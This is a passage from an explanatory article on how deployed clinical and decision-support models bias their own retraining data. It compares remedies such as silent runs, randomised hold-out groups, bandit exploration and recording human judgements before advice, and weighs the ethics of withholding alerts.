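Corbin and colleagues also used artificial data to show which measures are distorted by missing results. When results were more likely to be missing for easy cases, a model with a true AUC of 0.84 appeared to have one of 0.68, but its calibration still looked correct. When abnormal results were half as likely to be observed as normal ones, the AUC was right, but the perfectly calibrated model seemed to overestimate risk. So checking both measures is useful, but neither can replace the missing results.

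*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software Stanford has since built that can withhold advice at random or run a model silently, recording predictions without showing them to doctors. The researchers ran twelve laboratory models silently for five weeks in early 2023. The AUC was generally several percentage points lower than on older records, and for sodium it was 0.71 instead of 0.79. Because no doctor saw the predictions, they can't have caused the decline. A silent period before launch therefore gives a hospital a baseline that the new model's predictions haven't influenced, although other live models may still affect the records.

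*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised pilot of such an alert, covering 9,270 admissions to eight units in two hospitals. The alert discouraged repeat blood counts that were likely to be stable. Patients averaged 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after a displayed alert, compared with 1.82 in the comparison group, a reduction of 15%. The researchers found no adverse effect on the safety outcomes they measured. Withholding advice is also easy to justify here, because the usual harm to the patient is an unnecessary blood test.

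### Trying other recommendations

A hold-out group shows what happens without advice, but not whether different advice would have been better. Bandit methods test this by usually recommending the option that currently looks best, sometimes recommending another, and learning from the outcomes. The simplest version tries other options in a fixed share of cases. Another version, Thompson sampling, recommends each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

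In the earlier example, people chose action A in 90% of cases and action B in the rest, and the organisation needed about 4,600 cases to detect a five-point difference in success rates. If the system instead recommends B in a random 10% of cases and people always follow it, about the same number is enough, and the B cases are a fair sample of all cases. If B turns out to be five points worse, the experiment will produce about 23 fewer successes than recommending A every time.

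The system must log the probability of each recommendation at the time it makes the recommendation, because the probabilities change as the model learns and the analyst needs them to calculate weights. The system should also set a minimum probability to avoid very large weights.

People may still override a randomised recommendation, so the analyst should compare cases by what the system recommended, not by what people did. Suppose doctors treat 80% of patients when the system recommends treatment and 30% when it doesn't, and the event rates are 20% and 30% respectively. The recommendation lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that it affects patients only by changing who receives treatment, and that it never discourages a doctor from treating. Dividing the 10 points by the 50-point difference in treatment rates then shows that treatment lowers the risk by 20 points for patients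 whose treatment depended on the recommendation.

Exploration is common in online advertising and in news or product recommendation, where a poor choice wastes a moment of somebody's attention. Coding assistants do something similar when they sample their suggestions. Exploration is much less common in medicine, bail decisions and child welfare. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* gives concern for users' welfare as one reason an organisation may refuse to randomise. A hospital can reasonably explore only among options its doctors would consider acceptable for the patient, such as two standard drugs.

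Lenders have more freedom because only approvals produce outcomes, so they never have to reject anyone at random. Random approvals can still harm people who can't repay, so it is safest to start with small loans, like those in Monedo's experiment.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

Another option is to give everyone the advice, but only after they have made an initial decision. The record then contains both that initial decision, which the advice in that case did not influence, and the final one.

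Seeing a recommendation before making a judgment can strongly affect that judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A model trained only on their final readings would learn many of the wrong suggestions as expert opinions. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced consumers' ratings more when they appeared before the reviews than after them.

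In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared showing doctors an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. In their randomised trial, 70 US doctors used a customised version of GPT-4 to diagnose written cases based on real patients. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between the final scores was not statistically significant. However, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, so asking doctors to answer first may make those decisions worse.

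The trial also showed influence in the other direction, from the doctors to the AI. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answer. To keep the two opinions independent, the software should generate the advice from the case alone and save it before giving the AI the doctor's answer.

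Recording both stages also shows how the advice changed people's minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some had overlooked a finding, and others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An organisation that records confidence should therefore do so before people see the advice.

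The same design works outside medicine. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people chose a pension portfolio, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. Two versions of GPT given identical information recommended different portfolios, one much riskier than the other. A company that stored only the final portfolios could mistake the effect of switching models for a change in how much risk its customers wanted to take.

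Alternatively, a second person can judge the case without seeing the advice or the first person's decision. Routine breast screening typically uses two independent readings, with arbitration if the readers disagree, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. An organisation that can't do this for every case could send a random sample to a second reviewer.

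These methods work best when the label is a judgement, such as whether an image shows a tumour, and are less useful when it is a later event. A doctor's first decision shows what she would have done without the alert, but if she then changes the treatment, no one learns how her original plan would have turned out. She may also put less effort into an answer she expects to revise, and years of working with the system may already have shaped her judgement.

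### Whether withholding advice is fair

A patient who misses a useful warning because they were randomly assigned to the hold-out group has a reasonable complaint. Chislett and colleagues note that doctors have a duty to use accurate information available to them, and that a patient who doesn't know about the hold-out group may expect a score. Asking patients for consent would respect their choice but could bias the sample, while not asking could damage trust in the health service.

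The usual defence of a randomised trial is equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which option is better. Chislett and colleagues think this applies to a hold-out group only when a model is new. Once doctors know that a score helps, withholding it makes some patients worse off, and if it doesn't help, the hospital has no reason to use it.

They still defend hold-out groups in some settings, because the alternatives also harm people. Without updating, everyone's scores become less accurate, and updating on affected records may underestimate the risk of the patients in most danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it is often unethical not to use a hold-out group. The weakness of that argument is that their cost function adds up harm across the population, which doesn't settle whether some people should bear it for others. They accept that the method is ruled out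 if going without a score is unacceptable for even one person.

Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out group could be justified for SPARRA, because GPs consider many other facts and going without a score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, warns of an immediate danger to people already in hospital, who may be too ill to consent. They write that withholding its alerts would be a "gross violation" of research ethics. Unfortunately, an alert that prompts urgent, effective treatment is also likely to distort the data used to retrain the model.

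The argument about sepsis assumes that the alert helps. A hospital that has never tested this can't be sure, and alerts also lead to unnecessary drugs and distract staff. In South Wales, emergency admissions rose after practices introduced risk scores meant to reduce them. When there is real doubt about the benefit, a randomised test before full launch is easier to defend than using an untested system for every patient.

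Staged introduction can make such a test more acceptable. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually receives the model, in random order, and sites still waiting for it serve as the comparison group. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial that introduced an emergency-admission score to Welsh general practices this way. However, once the last site has joined, the trial stops producing data that the model hasn't influenced. Replacing version 1 with version 2 in stages would compare the two versions, but wouldn't show the risk without either.

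The effect of withholding advice on clinicians' trust is less clear. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on personal finance that compared an AI that always gave advice with one that withheld it for randomly chosen decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they had less advice to evaluate. Other people tended to accept less. This gives some reason to doubt that withholding advice always erodes trust. However, participants knew that the AI advised selectively, and no patient's health was at stake, so doctors might react differently to a warning withheld by chance.

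Asking people for their judgement before showing them the recommendation avoids most of these objections, and patients may prefer it. In the first of two experiments reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about imaginary consultations spontaneously favoured having doctors form their own assessment before consulting an AI.

A hospital can limit the harm of randomising alerts by doing so only near the decision threshold. If the threshold is 50, it might randomly choose which patients scoring between 45 and 55 trigger an alert. If the hospital has chosen the threshold well, the benefits and harms of responding are nearly equal for these patients, so none of them should lose much. *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients just above and below the threshold without randomising. Randomising lets the hospital compare patients across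 the whole range, because some patients with the same score trigger an alert and others don't.

Neither method provides evidence about patients with very high scores, whose records the alert may have changed most. Correct labels for these patients also seemed especially useful in simulations by Adam and colleagues. A compromise is to withhold half of the alerts at the cut-off, 10% at a score of 70 and 2% at a score of 90, and to weight the cases without alerts by 2, 10 and 50 respectively. The hospital can send every alert for patients in immediate danger, but it must then estimate their untreated risk from older records or from assumptions about how well the treatment works.
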